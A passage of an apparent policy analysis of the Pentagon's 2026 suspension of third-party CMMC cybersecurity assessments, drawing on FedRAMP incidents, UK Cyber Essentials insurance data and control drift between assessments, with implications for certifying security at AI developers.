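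Davies was blunter in her memo, calling CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly (Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). She gave a new task force 60 days to recommend reforms and asked for a framework that "replaces prohibitive, third-party compliance models". She had evidently made up her mind about much of the problem before the task force first met on 16 July.

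In a second memo, the under secretary for acquisition, Michael Duffey, told Pentagon staff how to carry out the suspension:

- They had to remove outside assessments and Level 3 requirements from open invitations to bid as soon as practicable.
- They had to remove the same requirements from existing contracts before extending them, or at the next routine change.
- In new contracts they could require only self-assessments, at Level 1 or Level 2, although they could add other security protections that the law allows.
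- They could not grant any CMMC waivers during the review.

Level 3 could hardly have continued alone, because a firm must first get a Level 2 certificate from a private assessor. Contractors' security duties did not change. Ramish and Prince, lawyers for government contractors, think the risk of a False Claims Act case may even have grown, because more now depends on a firm's own statements.

The Pentagon also asked companies to comment by 14 August on seven questions, which are listed in SBA Office of Advocacy (2026). The first asked for the five most prohibitive costs or burdens of complying with both CMMC and SP 800-171. A company could answer without saying which burdens came from the certification program and which from the underlying standard, so the request was a poor way to find out how much outside assessment itself cost.

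The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and more than 3,000 people attended meetings around the country. Davies said in September that over half of the respondents supported "putting this on hold and seeking some level of reform", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). Respondents could want reform without wanting to abolish outside assessment. Even The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the Pentagon that the program needed reforms.

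On 3 September, eight days before the task force's review was due, the Pentagon made the suspension harder to reverse. Its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued a class deviation, an instruction to depart from the normal purchasing rules across a whole category of contracts. It required contracting officers to remove outside assessments. Reversing the deviation takes more work than lifting a suspension, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause* describes the instruction as the third revision of the same deviation, so the Pentagon could presumably issue a fourth to restore the third-party stage.

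### Did the responses support the Pentagon's case?

On 26 October, Federal News Network published an investigation whose headline said the Pentagon's reasons were "falling apart". It had obtained details of internal Pentagon summaries covering 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*. Respondents frequently complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also complained about the price of outside assessments. (Hive Systems carries out CMMC assessments, so this reading of the evidence suits its business.)

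Contractors buy licenses and specialized systems mainly to meet SP 800-171, which the Pentagon left in force. They also have to write a security plan and score themselves whether or not an outsider checks the result. The suspension therefore does little to reduce several of the burdens companies raised most often.

But the summaries don't show that outside assessment is cheap, since the most common complaints aren't necessarily about the largest costs. The small manufacturer in the coalition's letter called the mandatory assessment "the largest cost with the least direct return." It argued that a firm's controls are already in place by the time it is ready for an assessor, so the money buys only a certificate.

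This is true of a firm that would have met the standard anyway. The earlier audits suggest that many other firms probably do the work because they expect to be assessed. Certification then leads these firms to spend money that their contracts already required them to spend. If the suspension saves a contractor much more than the price of an assessment, the contractor was probably not going to meet the standard without a check.

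The Pentagon could reasonably prefer keeping a small supplier with weak security to losing it. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer involved in early debates about CMMC, told Washington Technology that the Pentagon used to think cyber protection mattered more than the burden, and that "maybe the math is flipping." If so, the consistent policy would be to relax some of the requirements openly. The Pentagon has instead kept all 110 requirements and suspended the outside check, so the main way for firms to avoid the cost is to fail to comply.

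Davies's office also had objections unrelated to price. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* (2026) lists the five that the Cyber AB relayed to assessment companies: it was unclear what counted as CUI, CMMC neglected production lines, its standards were old, it focused too much on compliance, and the threat of False Claims Act cases was enough to make firms comply.

Hive Systems accepted parts of this. It had carried out more than 40 assessments in CMMC's first year and found that firms could not defer over half of the requirements they failed. It rejected the last objection, pointing out that only about 1,800 of the roughly 80,000 firms expected to need a certificate had one. That is weak evidence, because most contracts did not yet require certificates and a firm could meet the standard without getting one. The failed audits from before CMMC are stronger evidence against the objection.

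### Too much information marked as CUI

The most widely shared complaint is that the government marks too much material as CUI. A contracting officer who is unsure which parts of a document are sensitive may mark the whole document. The prime contractor then sends the package to its suppliers, and each one that receives it needs Level 2 security. Hive Systems notes that contractors are not authorized to remove the label themselves. One company in the coalition's letter had received material marked as CUI that seemed to contain only public information about companies.

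CSIS reports that prime contractors have increasingly required CMMC Level 2 from small suppliers whose work doesn't currently involve CUI, in case the prime contractors need to share some later. This protects the prime contractor, but the supplier may have to pay to protect information it never receives.

Davies's office acknowledged in a LinkedIn post that "inconsistent" marking had caused problems. A common proposal is portion marking, which labels each sensitive part of a document separately. Lattie told the House subcommittee on 18 November that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs, and that the Pentagon's task force had reached the same conclusion.

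Portion marking would help less with engineering drawings. Allison Giddens, co-owner of the Georgia manufacturer Win-Tech, said at the same hearing that customers often ask her to share only what a supplier needs. But a company that heat-treats metal parts needs the technical details, and cutting up a drawing would remove some of them. She wanted subcontractors to be able to ask the government directly whether something is CUI and get an answer by a fixed deadline. Other witnesses suggested secure online workspaces, where suppliers could use sensitive files without building their own systems to store them. Giddens thought this could help, but machinists would still need printed drawings on the shop floor.

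A certification scheme for AI developers would largely avoid the labeling problem, because a company knows which files contain its model weights.

### What might replace the old plan

In late October, Federal News Network reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems' summary of that article lists clearer CUI marking, more consistent guidance for assessors and better explanations of which systems need protection. Changes that could take longer include giving credit for work under other security standards, changing the deadlines for fixing some gaps and moving to Revision 3 of SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. These were only options, and the pause was still in place at the November hearing.

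Giving credit for other assessments would save money for firms that already pay for them. One company told the coalition that independent assessors already examine it every year against SP 800-171 and SP 800-53, the larger catalog behind FedRAMP, but that CMMC requires a separate assessment and another security plan. Moving to Revision 3 of SP 800-171 might also prevent duplication, because the government has proposed that version for civilian contracts, though firms that have just built their systems around Revision 2 would face some transition costs.

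Some proposals would subsidize compliance instead of reducing the requirements. CSIS suggests ten-year SBA loans, which contractors could repay through their contract prices, and points to grant programs in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon. EDUCAUSE (2026), an association for technology in higher education, asked the Pentagon to let universities consult its compliance specialists. EDUCAUSE members complained that vague requirements and paperwork divert resources from security. With free, authoritative advice, some firms might not need to hire a consultant to guess what an assessor will accept.

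### Who lost by preparing early

Many contractors kept pursuing certification despite the suspension. In a Redspin survey from the summer of 2026, 78.2 percent of contractors were still working toward certification or already had a Level 2 certificate, while 21.9 percent had delayed or significantly slowed their efforts (MeriTalk, 2026). About a fifth had paused spending on certification.

The survey is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Redspin sells help with CMMC preparation and assessments (Redspin, *Reforming CMMC RFI*, 2026), so it benefits if firms appear to be pressing ahead. MeriTalk does not give the number of respondents, but the percentages fit a sample of about 64. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points. The 78.2 percent also includes firms that had finished before the suspension and could no longer change their minds.

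Prime contractors may keep requiring outside certification even though the Pentagon no longer does. Only 23.3 percent of those surveyed said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their suppliers, and 39.5 percent had not decided. Ramish and Prince point out that the July memo did not explain how companies should remove these requirements from subcontracts. A small supplier might therefore still need a certificate to keep its largest customer.

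Firms without such a customer have gained less from certification. By August, C3PAOs had issued about 2,000 certificates, for which contractors had paid roughly $62 million at the Pentagon's estimate of $31,000 each. Preparation probably cost them more. Certified firms now have to recover this money while bidding against rivals that put off certification. A certificate issued in June 2026 expires in June 2029, so if outside assessments become mandatory again in early 2029, its holder will soon have to pay for another.

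These firms did what the government had asked, but they would have saved money by waiting. If the Pentagon announces another deadline, many contractors may therefore delay until the requirement appears in a contract. Assessors would then face a rush of customers, and the Pentagon might have to postpone again. David Berteau, a former head of the Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, told Washington Technology that the industry was back to self-assessment and "in 10 years, we haven't made any progress."

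AI developers could easily afford assessments at CMMC's prices. SBA's highest estimate is less than 1 percent of what OpenAI reportedly spent training GPT-4. However, protecting model weights against a hostile state would cost far more than meeting SP 800-171. Developers would also have the same reason as defense contractors to delay if they expected the government to drop the requirement before enforcing it.

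Assessment companies also have to find other work during the suspension. Hive Systems now advertises advice to contractors that have stopped seeking certification, noting that it can tell them what to fix because it isn't certifying them. CMMC bars assessors for three years from certifying companies they have helped prepare, so if many assessors take on this work, contractors may have fewer eligible assessors to choose from when certification resumes.

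## Are certified systems breached less often?

No published figures seem to show whether systems certified under CMMC or FedRAMP are breached less often. The best numbers come from Cyber Essentials, a British scheme. Its members make far fewer insurance claims than other organizations, though careful organizations may also be the most likely to join. Failures of FedRAMP-authorized cloud services are better documented, but a few well-known cases can't show how common such failures are.

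### Compliance and security

A firm complies with a standard if it meets its listed requirements, and it is secure if attackers fail to get what they want. A compliant firm can still lose its secrets if the list leaves out something attackers exploit, if the weak point lies outside the assessment boundary, if the assessor misses a fault, or if an official approves the system despite one. A secure firm can also fail its assessment. A machine shop, for example, might guard its drawings well but never have written a security plan.

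The cleanest test of certification would be to require it of randomly chosen firms and compare thefts from those firms with thefts from the rest. A phased rollout can come close to this. If the Pentagon had randomly chosen which contracts needed an outside certificate first, it could have compared those contractors with the ones still waiting. Without random selection, comparing certified firms with uncertified ones is a much weaker test, because the two groups probably differ in size, budget and attitude to security.

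Thefts are also hard to count. Firms with good monitoring discover break-ins that careless firms never notice, so a successful scheme could increase reported breaches while reducing actual ones.

### The Pentagon's missing measure

In the law that led to CMMC, Congress told the Pentagon to develop quantitative metrics showing whether its framework reduced the loss of CUI over time. In December 2021, GAO found that the Pentagon had no such measure. It was counting trained assessors and authorized assessment companies, which showed how much of the program existed but not whether it worked. GAO suggested counting how often intruders copied Pentagon data from contractors' networks. Officials said they had been busy designing and running the pilot.

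The Pentagon agreed to develop outcome measures, and GAO now lists its recommendation as implemented, but the Pentagon produced only a plan, in March 2023. The plan proposed matching anonymized assessment results to individual NIST requirements to help judge how effective each requirement is. Those results can show which requirements firms fail most often, but the Pentagon would have to combine them with contractors' incident reports to find out whether failing a requirement leads to theft.

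The Pentagon does not appear to have published any outcome figures since. It has had little time to collect them, because CMMC requirements entered contracts only in November 2025. Still, when it suspended the third-party stage over cost eight months later, it had estimates of the cost of certification but no public measure of its effect on breaches.

The suspension has created a chance to test whether certified systems are breached less often. Some contractors had their certificates by July 2026, while others had prepared for an assessment and then stopped. Researchers could compare incident reports from the two groups. This would be an imperfect test, but both groups had decided to seek certification, so they should be more alike than certified and uncertified firms in general.

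### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The nonprofit news organization ProPublica reported that the hackers had got into Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC), which FedRAMP had authorized.

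When someone logs in to Microsoft's webmail, the company's identity system issues a token that the email service accepts as proof of who the user is. Microsoft signs its tokens with secret keys so that the service can recognize real ones. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to make their own tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open government and business mailboxes too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing keys by hand after a large outage, and it had not finished building a system to replace them automatically. When the Board completed its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers got the key.

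The Board called the theft preventable and put most of the blame on Microsoft's security culture. It also found that the government's compliance requirements did not consistently include good management of signing keys. The main failure of certification was therefore in the standard, since an assessor could have confirmed every required control while the old key stayed in use. The scope of the assessment may also have contributed, because the key came from a consumer system that a review of the government service might not have covered.

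The missing requirements would have matched what some cloud providers already did, and the standard had fallen more than a decade behind the best of them. The Board listed practices that would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the theft, and at least one major provider already used each of them. Google redesigned its identity system after a 2009 attack that security companies link to the same group, and other large cloud providers had also strengthened theirs.

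The Board asked NIST to update its control catalog and FedRAMP to re-examine some older authorizations. It also proposed a simpler check, in which the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would confirm each year with the major cloud companies which of these practices they used, then publish the results, including any refusal to answer.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license. A customer without that license could have lost just as much email and had no such record of it. In September 2023, Microsoft published a post with a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. It soon realized that it had no evidence for this explanation, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

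### Engineers in China

The Pentagon requires anyone who works with its sensitive cloud data to be an American citizen, national or permanent resident. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft nonetheless used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon systems. The engineers sent commands to a "digital escort", an American with a security clearance, who entered them into the government's system. The escorts often lacked the skill to judge what the commands did, and one told ProPublica that "we really can't tell" whether the engineers' work is malicious. One staffing company advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour.

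Microsoft said that its foreign workers had no direct access to customers' data and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. ProPublica could not establish whether anyone had used the arrangement to attack the government, so this was a serious exposure but not a known breach. Microsoft later confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorts in GCC, the service that hackers broke into in 2023. The Board's report on that theft does not mention escorts.

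The citizenship rule was clear enough, but officials approved an arrangement that got around it. In February 2025, Microsoft sent the Pentagon's IT agency a 125-page security plan, which ProPublica obtained. In it, Microsoft explained that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel", but not that some of these people were foreigners working abroad. The agency accepted the plan. Microsoft's wording made the omission easy to miss, but officials could have asked who the unscreened people were.

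It is less clear whether the assessor also failed. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, the assessment company it paid, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not say whether its assessors knew that the unscreened workers could be foreign, and it strongly denied that clients could buy a favorable result. CMMC assessors could face the same difficulty if a firm's security plan is accurate but omits the most important fact.

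Microsoft had used engineers in China for Pentagon work for nearly a decade, through repeated government reviews, before journalists exposed the arrangement. The company then ended it. The Department of Defense sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, ordered an outside audit, and began its own investigation into whether anyone had tampered with the department's systems. In September 2025, the department banned cloud vendors from using staff based in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, ProPublica reported.

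### Approval without the diagrams

Microsoft sells a stricter service, GCC High, for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and defense contractors use it too. ProPublica reported in 2026, based on internal documents and interviews, that FedRAMP authorized the service in December 2024 even though FedRAMP's own reviewers did not think they could judge how secure it was.

The Justice Department had approved GCC High in early 2020, after an outside assessment. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. Microsoft said diagramming every part of the service was too difficult, so the reviewers agreed to start with email. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company but still lacked the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review.

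A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of GCC High's many services and found problems with how Microsoft looked for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP authorized the product anyway, with a warning to agencies about unknown risks. It explained in an internal summary that refusing would affect the agencies already using GCC High. Because FedRAMP let agencies use the product during the review, each year of delay had made refusing harder.

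The decision-maker clearly failed here, and the assessors may have too. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that two assessment companies, Coalfire and Kratos, admitted privately in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence if they were unwilling to put them in reports their clients would see. If the reviewer is right, the usual worry about firms paying their own assessors was justified here. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted.

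GCC High may still be secure, and ProPublica did not report a theft from it. But if nobody ever breaks in, a simple count of breaches would make FedRAMP look successful, even though its reviewers never established how the service protects its data. A regulator of AI developers could face similar pressure if a company failed its assessment after government agencies had come to depend on its models.

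### Insurance claims in Britain

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government introduced in 2014, is a much simpler scheme than CMMC. Its basic level is a self-assessment that a certification body verifies, and it covers five areas of security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified*. These include firewalls, software updates and control over who can use an account. A second level, Cyber Essentials Plus, is more demanding. In the year to June 2025, certification bodies issued 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates (UK government figures).

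The evidence for Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme comes mainly from insurance claims. In 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre reported that certified organizations made 80 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister later put the difference at 92 percent and said it proved the scheme worked.

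Comparing holders of the same policy accounts for differences in coverage, but not for differences between the organizations themselves. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organizations, less than 1 percent, held a certificate in early 2024. Those that volunteered may already have had better staff, newer equipment or more interest in security. But not all of them joined out of caution, since a certificate can also help a business win government contracts.

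Suppose, for example, that 50 in every 1,000 uncertified organizations make a claim each year. A rate 92 percent lower means that 4 in every 1,000 certified organizations do. The scheme prevented 46 claims if those certified organizations would otherwise have made 50, but only 6 if they were careful enough to have made 10 without it. For the scheme to have had no effect, its members would need to have been 12.5 times less likely to claim even without certification. Carefulness alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the scheme probably helps, but by less than 92 percent.

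Differences in how organizations use their insurance could also exaggerate the effect. Many certification providers include free insurance with the certificate, and an organization that never shopped for a policy may forget it has one. The government sometimes says instead that certified organizations make "92% fewer" claims. Because so few organizations are certified, this figure is useful only if it compares claim rates rather than total claims.

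The government also commissioned Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). According to the government's summary, it found that the scheme protects organizations of all sizes, including large ones that use other security standards (UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*). The evaluation cited the National Cyber Security Centre's 80 percent figure for insurance claims, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure.

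Even if the whole difference were real, it would not show that CMMC needs outside assessors. Basic certificates outnumber Plus certificates by about three to one, and the headline figure combines the two. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a short list of controls and a light check of the organization's own answers.

### Criminals and foreign spies

Many attacks exploit basic weaknesses, such as outdated software or poor control of accounts. Defense contractors that fix these weaknesses to pass an assessment should therefore suffer fewer break-ins by criminals looking for easy victims, even if the fixes would not stop a spy. This is the strongest argument for certification, and the British figures support it.

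The 2023 theft of State Department email is the best case against the claim that certified systems are breached less often. The hackers went through Microsoft's identity system, which the department could not inspect, so they did not need to find an outdated laptop or guess an official's password. The department could have met every requirement on its own network and still had its email stolen.

Reasonably good evidence shows that basic controls reduce common attacks, and certification is one way to get firms to adopt them. There is no comparable evidence that today's certificates stop capable states. Insurance data can't provide it, because victims don't file claims for thefts they never notice. The Microsoft cases don't show that certification is useless against states, because nobody knows how many attacks FedRAMP's controls have blocked, and the hackers in 2023 relied on mistakes that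 a more up-to-date standard could have ruled out.

Thefts of model weights would be even harder to count than thefts of email. The State Department noticed the 2023 theft because the hackers were reading its own mailboxes. A thief who copied an AI developer's weights would leave no trace in customers' accounts, so a developer with no reported thefts might be secure or might have failed to notice one.

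## Does a certificate stay true between assessments?

A CMMC certificate lasts three years, but it describes a firm's systems only as the assessor found them. The firm keeps changing those systems afterward, and some changes undo controls the assessor checked, a problem security specialists call "drift".

Security can drift without anyone deciding to lower it. Suppose a machine shop passes its Level 2 assessment in January. In March it adds a server for a new customer's drawings, and nobody turns on logging. In May a programmer moves to sales but keeps his access to the drawings. In July an engineer leaves, and the shop closes her email account but forgets her remote login. In September the maker of the shop's firewall announces a serious flaw while the only person who installs patches is on holiday. The following January, a senior official could sign the annual affirmation in good faith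 without knowing about any of this.

One such failure could be enough to make the shop fail a new assessment. More than half of the 110 requirements can't be deferred, so if all were equally likely to fail, the shop would probably lose its status over a single random failure. CMMC allows for some temporary problems that a firm has noticed and is fixing, so the greater danger is from problems it hasn't noticed.

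### What The Cyber AB found after passing

After DIBCAC confirmed that it met the standard, The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's assessors, had to switch from preparing for an assessment to maintaining its security every day. It told the Pentagon in August 2026 that it was having difficulties with three parts of this work.

New equipment, cloud services and software can shift the assessment boundary or give intruders an unmonitored way in, unless someone strictly controls each change. Routine checks also tire people out. The Cyber AB lists weekly log reviews, vulnerability scans, patch checks and quarterly access reviews. Software can collect much of the evidence, but people still have to organize and analyze it. Staff also have to keep the security plan, network diagrams and inventories consistent with the real system, and adjust access whenever someone joins or leaves.

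Weekly log reviews alone add up to about 156 over a three-year certificate. If a firm skips a year of them, the next assessor may notice the gap in the records, but by then any warnings in those logs will be old.

The Cyber AB does not say that any of its controls failed, and it was arguing for changes that would give its assessors more work between assessments. Still, it pays an outside company to monitor its systems, and a lapse would badly embarrass it. A small manufacturer without that help or incentive probably finds it harder to maintain its controls.

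### How often each program checks

A CMMC assessor checks all 110 requirements every three years. Between assessments, the Pentagon receives only an annual affirmation of compliance from a senior official at the firm. Under the rule in the eCFR, the department verifies that the firm has submitted this statement, not that the statement is true. A DIBCAC investigation can make a firm ineligible for new contracts, but DIBCAC opens one only after someone gives it a reason to.

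Level 3 firms must also run software that detects misconfigured or unauthorized equipment and keeps an up-to-date inventory. This should catch some drift quickly, but the rule does not require firms to pass the software's alerts to the Pentagon.

FedRAMP's traditional route has more frequent checks. Each month the provider scans its service for known software flaws and sends the results to its government customers, along with an updated remediation plan. Each year an independent assessor retests some of the security controls. The monthly scans can find an unpatched server, but they can't detect physical security lapses, such as a former engineer still having a key to the building.

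The consequences of poor monitoring under this route have been unsettled. FedRAMP acknowledged that its requirements changed "unexpectedly and abruptly" in July 2024, when the White House replaced the program's earlier guidance. It later proposed a clearer timetable for correcting providers that fall short. According to RegScale, a compliance software vendor, FedRAMP would apply corrective actions over a 12-month period that restarts after each new failure.

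FedRAMP has since set a stricter deadline, and every certified service must follow new rules for detecting and reporting vulnerabilities from 7 December 2026. The rules replace the fixed monthly cycle with continuous, risk-based checking. Elevate Consult reports that providers have until 7 March 2027 to comply under a corrective plan, after which FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that still does not.

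FedRAMP 20x, the newer route, relies most on automation. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* require a provider to keep checking its own Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of the outcomes it must achieve. The provider must check servers, accounts and other things that software can inspect at least every seven days for Low-impact systems, according to Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Accelerates Continuous Validation*, and at least every three days for more demanding ones. It must check everything else at least every three months.

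When a check fails, or the checking process itself breaks down, the provider must treat the failure as a vulnerability and handle it under the vulnerability rules. This creates work for the provider's engineers but does not automatically end the certification. Providers therefore have less reason to hide small failures than they would if each one were punished.

Some of the indicators also aim to prevent drift. FedRAMP wants providers to make changes by redeploying systems from version-controlled files, wherever reasonable, instead of altering the running system directly. To open a network port, for example, an engineer edits a file that describes the server, and software builds a new server from it. The file's history shows who made the change, and any undocumented change to the old server is lost when that server is replaced. A modern cloud company can work this way, but a machine shop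 can't do the same with equipment such as a 20-year-old milling machine, which can't be rebuilt from a file.

Customers do not necessarily learn about problems sooner when providers check more often. FedRAMP is moving providers from monthly submissions to quarterly reports, which they must send to all the parties that need them, according to its *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026). Providers also host a quarterly meeting where agencies can ask questions. A provider might discover a failure within three days, but an agency that relied only on the quarterly report might not hear of it for three months.

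### When a change is large enough to need a new assessment

Both programs treat large changes separately from ordinary drift. The CMMC rule, as quoted by Secureframe, another compliance software vendor, requires a new assessment and affirmation if a firm "makes significant changes within the CMMC Assessment Scope." Secureframe calls the rule's language on this point brief and largely definitional. In practice, the firm is the first to judge whether a change is significant, and it has a financial reason to decide that it isn't.

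The new assessment covers everything, even if only a small part changed. If the machine shop makes two significant changes during its certificate's term, it will pay for three full assessments within three years. The Pentagon estimates that an assessor costs about $31,000, so the shop would pay about $93,000 in fees instead of $31,000. The Cyber AB warns that this discourages firms from modernizing their systems, even when the new equipment would be more secure.

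It proposes a "delta" assessment, in which the assessor checks only what the change affected. The Pentagon would first have to amend the CMMC rule, which requires a firm to meet all the requirements in its certification assessment. The proposal would benefit The Cyber AB's assessors, who could sell more small assessments, but would remove a perverse incentive.

A delta assessment would catch little ordinary drift, though. The departed engineer's login is still open because nobody changed anything, and an assessor who looked only at the shop's new server would not find it. Delta assessments could therefore replace the repeated full assessments that large changes trigger, but not the regularly scheduled ones.

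FedRAMP once proposed a similar approach, limiting follow-on assessments under 20x to significant changes since the previous assessment. The final rules are stricter, at least for Class B services, which are meant for small-scale or light use. These providers must have an assessor cover all their indicators at least once a year, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the final rules also formalize providers' duty to tell their customers about significant changes. An agency therefore doesn't have to wait for the annual assessment to learn that a service has moved to new infrastructure.

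### How long a failure stays hidden

If a control fails at a random time and nobody notices until the next scheduled check, which always catches it, the failure stays hidden for an average of half the interval between checks. That is 18 months with checks every three years and about two weeks with monthly checks.

Suppose software can check only half the controls and does so monthly, while an assessor checks the rest every three years. The average is then halfway between half a month and 18 months, or a little over nine months. The table shows this and several other hypothetical schedules.

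| Illustrative schedule | Average time a failure stays hidden |
|---|---|
| All controls every three years | 18 months |
| All controls every year | 6 months |
| All controls every month | About 2 weeks |
| Half every month, half every three years | About 9 months |
| Half every three days, half every three years | About 9 months |
| Half every month, half every year | About 3 months |
| 70 percent every three days, 30 percent every three months | About 2 weeks |

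If half of the controls are checked automatically and the other half only every three years, speeding up the automated checks from monthly to every three days barely changes the average wait between checks. Checking the other half every year instead cuts that average by about two-thirds. A government that wants to reduce drift might therefore get more from annual visits by a human assessor than from a faster scanner, although a fast scanner is still valuable for software flaws that criminals start exploiting within days.

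The last row roughly follows the 20x pilot for Moderate-level services. Providers in that pilot had to automate the checks for at least 70 percent of their indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Two weeks is far better than 18 months, but the comparison overstates 20x's advantage because the provider carries out these checks itself, while CMMC uses an outside assessor. Each indicator also covers several controls, so automating 70 percent of the indicators doesn't mean automating 70 percent of the controls.

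Failures also pile up. If four of the machine shop's controls fail each year, as in the example above, and it fixes them only at the next assessment, it will have six broken controls on average and 12 just before the assessor returns. With monthly checks of every control, it would usually have none.

Real firms find many problems on their own, so these figures overstate how long failures last. CMMC's annual affirmation could also shorten them. If the official who signs it has staff recheck every control first, the average length of a failure falls from 18 months to six, but it stays at 18 if the official signs without a recheck.

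However, the calculation may understate how long outsiders are unaware of a failure, because firms know when their assessment is coming and fix problems beforehand. If the shop closes the engineer's old login a week before the assessor arrives, the assessor may record a working control, and the Pentagon may never learn that the control had been broken for two years.

### What automated checks miss

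Many security controls concern people, buildings and procedures. CMMC's requirements include training staff, escorting visitors and keeping track of keys. Software can count how many employees finished a course or confirm that the visitor log has entries, but it can't check whether an escort stayed with the visitor. A camera might help, but someone would have to watch the footage.

Even for technical controls, software checks only what the firm sets it to check. Under 20x, the provider documents what it will check, how and how often. FedRAMP's example description of one group of accounts is "all employees with privileged access that are members of the Admin group." A check on that group would miss an employee who had the same access but wasn't a member. The omission could be an honest mistake, or the provider might have chosen the narrower check because it always passes.

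Automation therefore changes the assessor's job. The pilot rules require assessors to examine whether the provider's checks are effective and cover the whole service. Assessors may use screenshots and other static output only to judge whether the process that produced it is accurate. This is sensible, because a badly written check can produce the same wrong result every three days for a year, and a customer could easily mistake more than 100 passing results for strong evidence.

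The monitoring data also needs protection, because a live list of unpatched servers and accounts without multi-factor authentication would be very useful to an attacker. If every defense contractor sent such a list to one Pentagon database, a single break-in could expose the weak points of the whole industry. Firms could send only pass-or-fail results and keep the details on their own systems, but then the Pentagon would again depend on each firm's summary of its own security.

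Finally, monitoring helps only if someone acts on it. Bob Costello, who has served as chief information officer of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, told Secureframe that security teams get thousands of alerts a day and struggle to know which ones matter. He thinks AI can help sort them. That seems likely, but someone would also have to catch the alerts that the model wrongly dismissed.

Past cases show that it matters whether someone reads the logs. The State Department caught the 2023 email theft because its staff were watching a log, but three of the nine contractors in the inspector general's 2019 audit did not produce and review activity reports.

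Agencies using FedRAMP services may not read everything they receive. A May 2026 preview of FedRAMP's rules says agencies must review each periodic report to see whether changes to the service affect the risk they accepted, and must notify FedRAMP of serious concerns. It says only that they "should" assign appropriate staff to the reviews. An agency with dozens of cloud services would receive dozens of reports every quarter, and most agencies had not reviewed even one 20x package by May 2026.

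### Can continuous checks replace the assessor?

The Pentagon wants to rely less on occasional assessments. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, described compliance as "a point-in-time check of where are you right now" and argued that security has to be continuous and keep pace with the threat, DefenseScoop reported. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) dates her remarks to 9 September 2026.

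She is right about drift, but suspending outside assessments does nothing to reduce it, because Level 2 contractors now assess themselves at the same three-year interval. Davies acknowledged that assessors were asking how the government would prove that contractors follow its policies, and said the Pentagon still had to resolve this.

One possible check between assessments is automated penetration testing, in which AI software tries to break into a firm's systems. Secureframe, which sells compliance automation, says such tests can run hourly, daily or after every software change. Because the tests imitate an attacker, they may find a weakness that no requirement on a checklist covers. They could also reveal a forgotten login within hours.

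After the suspension, McGraw argued in *AI penetration testing cannot replace independent cybersecurity assurance* against substituting these tests for outside assessment. The argument is fairly strong. A failed attack shows that one method did not work on one day, and the firm might have told the software to skip its weakest systems. The test also provides little evidence about whether staff would notice a real intruder or whether the firm screens new hires. If the firm chooses the tool, sets its limits and reports the result, the test is a kind of self-assessment, though a more informative one than a questionnaire.

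The Cyber AB takes a middle position. It wants CMMC to include penetration testing and to allow lighter assessments for firms that can demonstrate continuous monitoring. But it says that under the international standard for inspection firms, AI tools can't be the sole authority for issuing a certificate. The latest version, ISO/IEC 17020:2026, lets assessors use AI within limits and leaves people responsible for the result. The Cyber AB has an interest in keeping human assessors, but the division of labor makes sense, because software is better at checking the same setting thousands of times, while an independent assessor is better placed to judge whether it is the right setting and whether the firm has left anything out.

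### Why the interval matters more for AI developers

A machine shop may use much the same network for years, but an AI developer can train a new model and move to a new computing cluster within months. A developer that produces a new leading model every six months will create six during the term of a three-year certificate, none of which existed when the assessor visited. The most valuable weights may sit in a data center built after the assessment.

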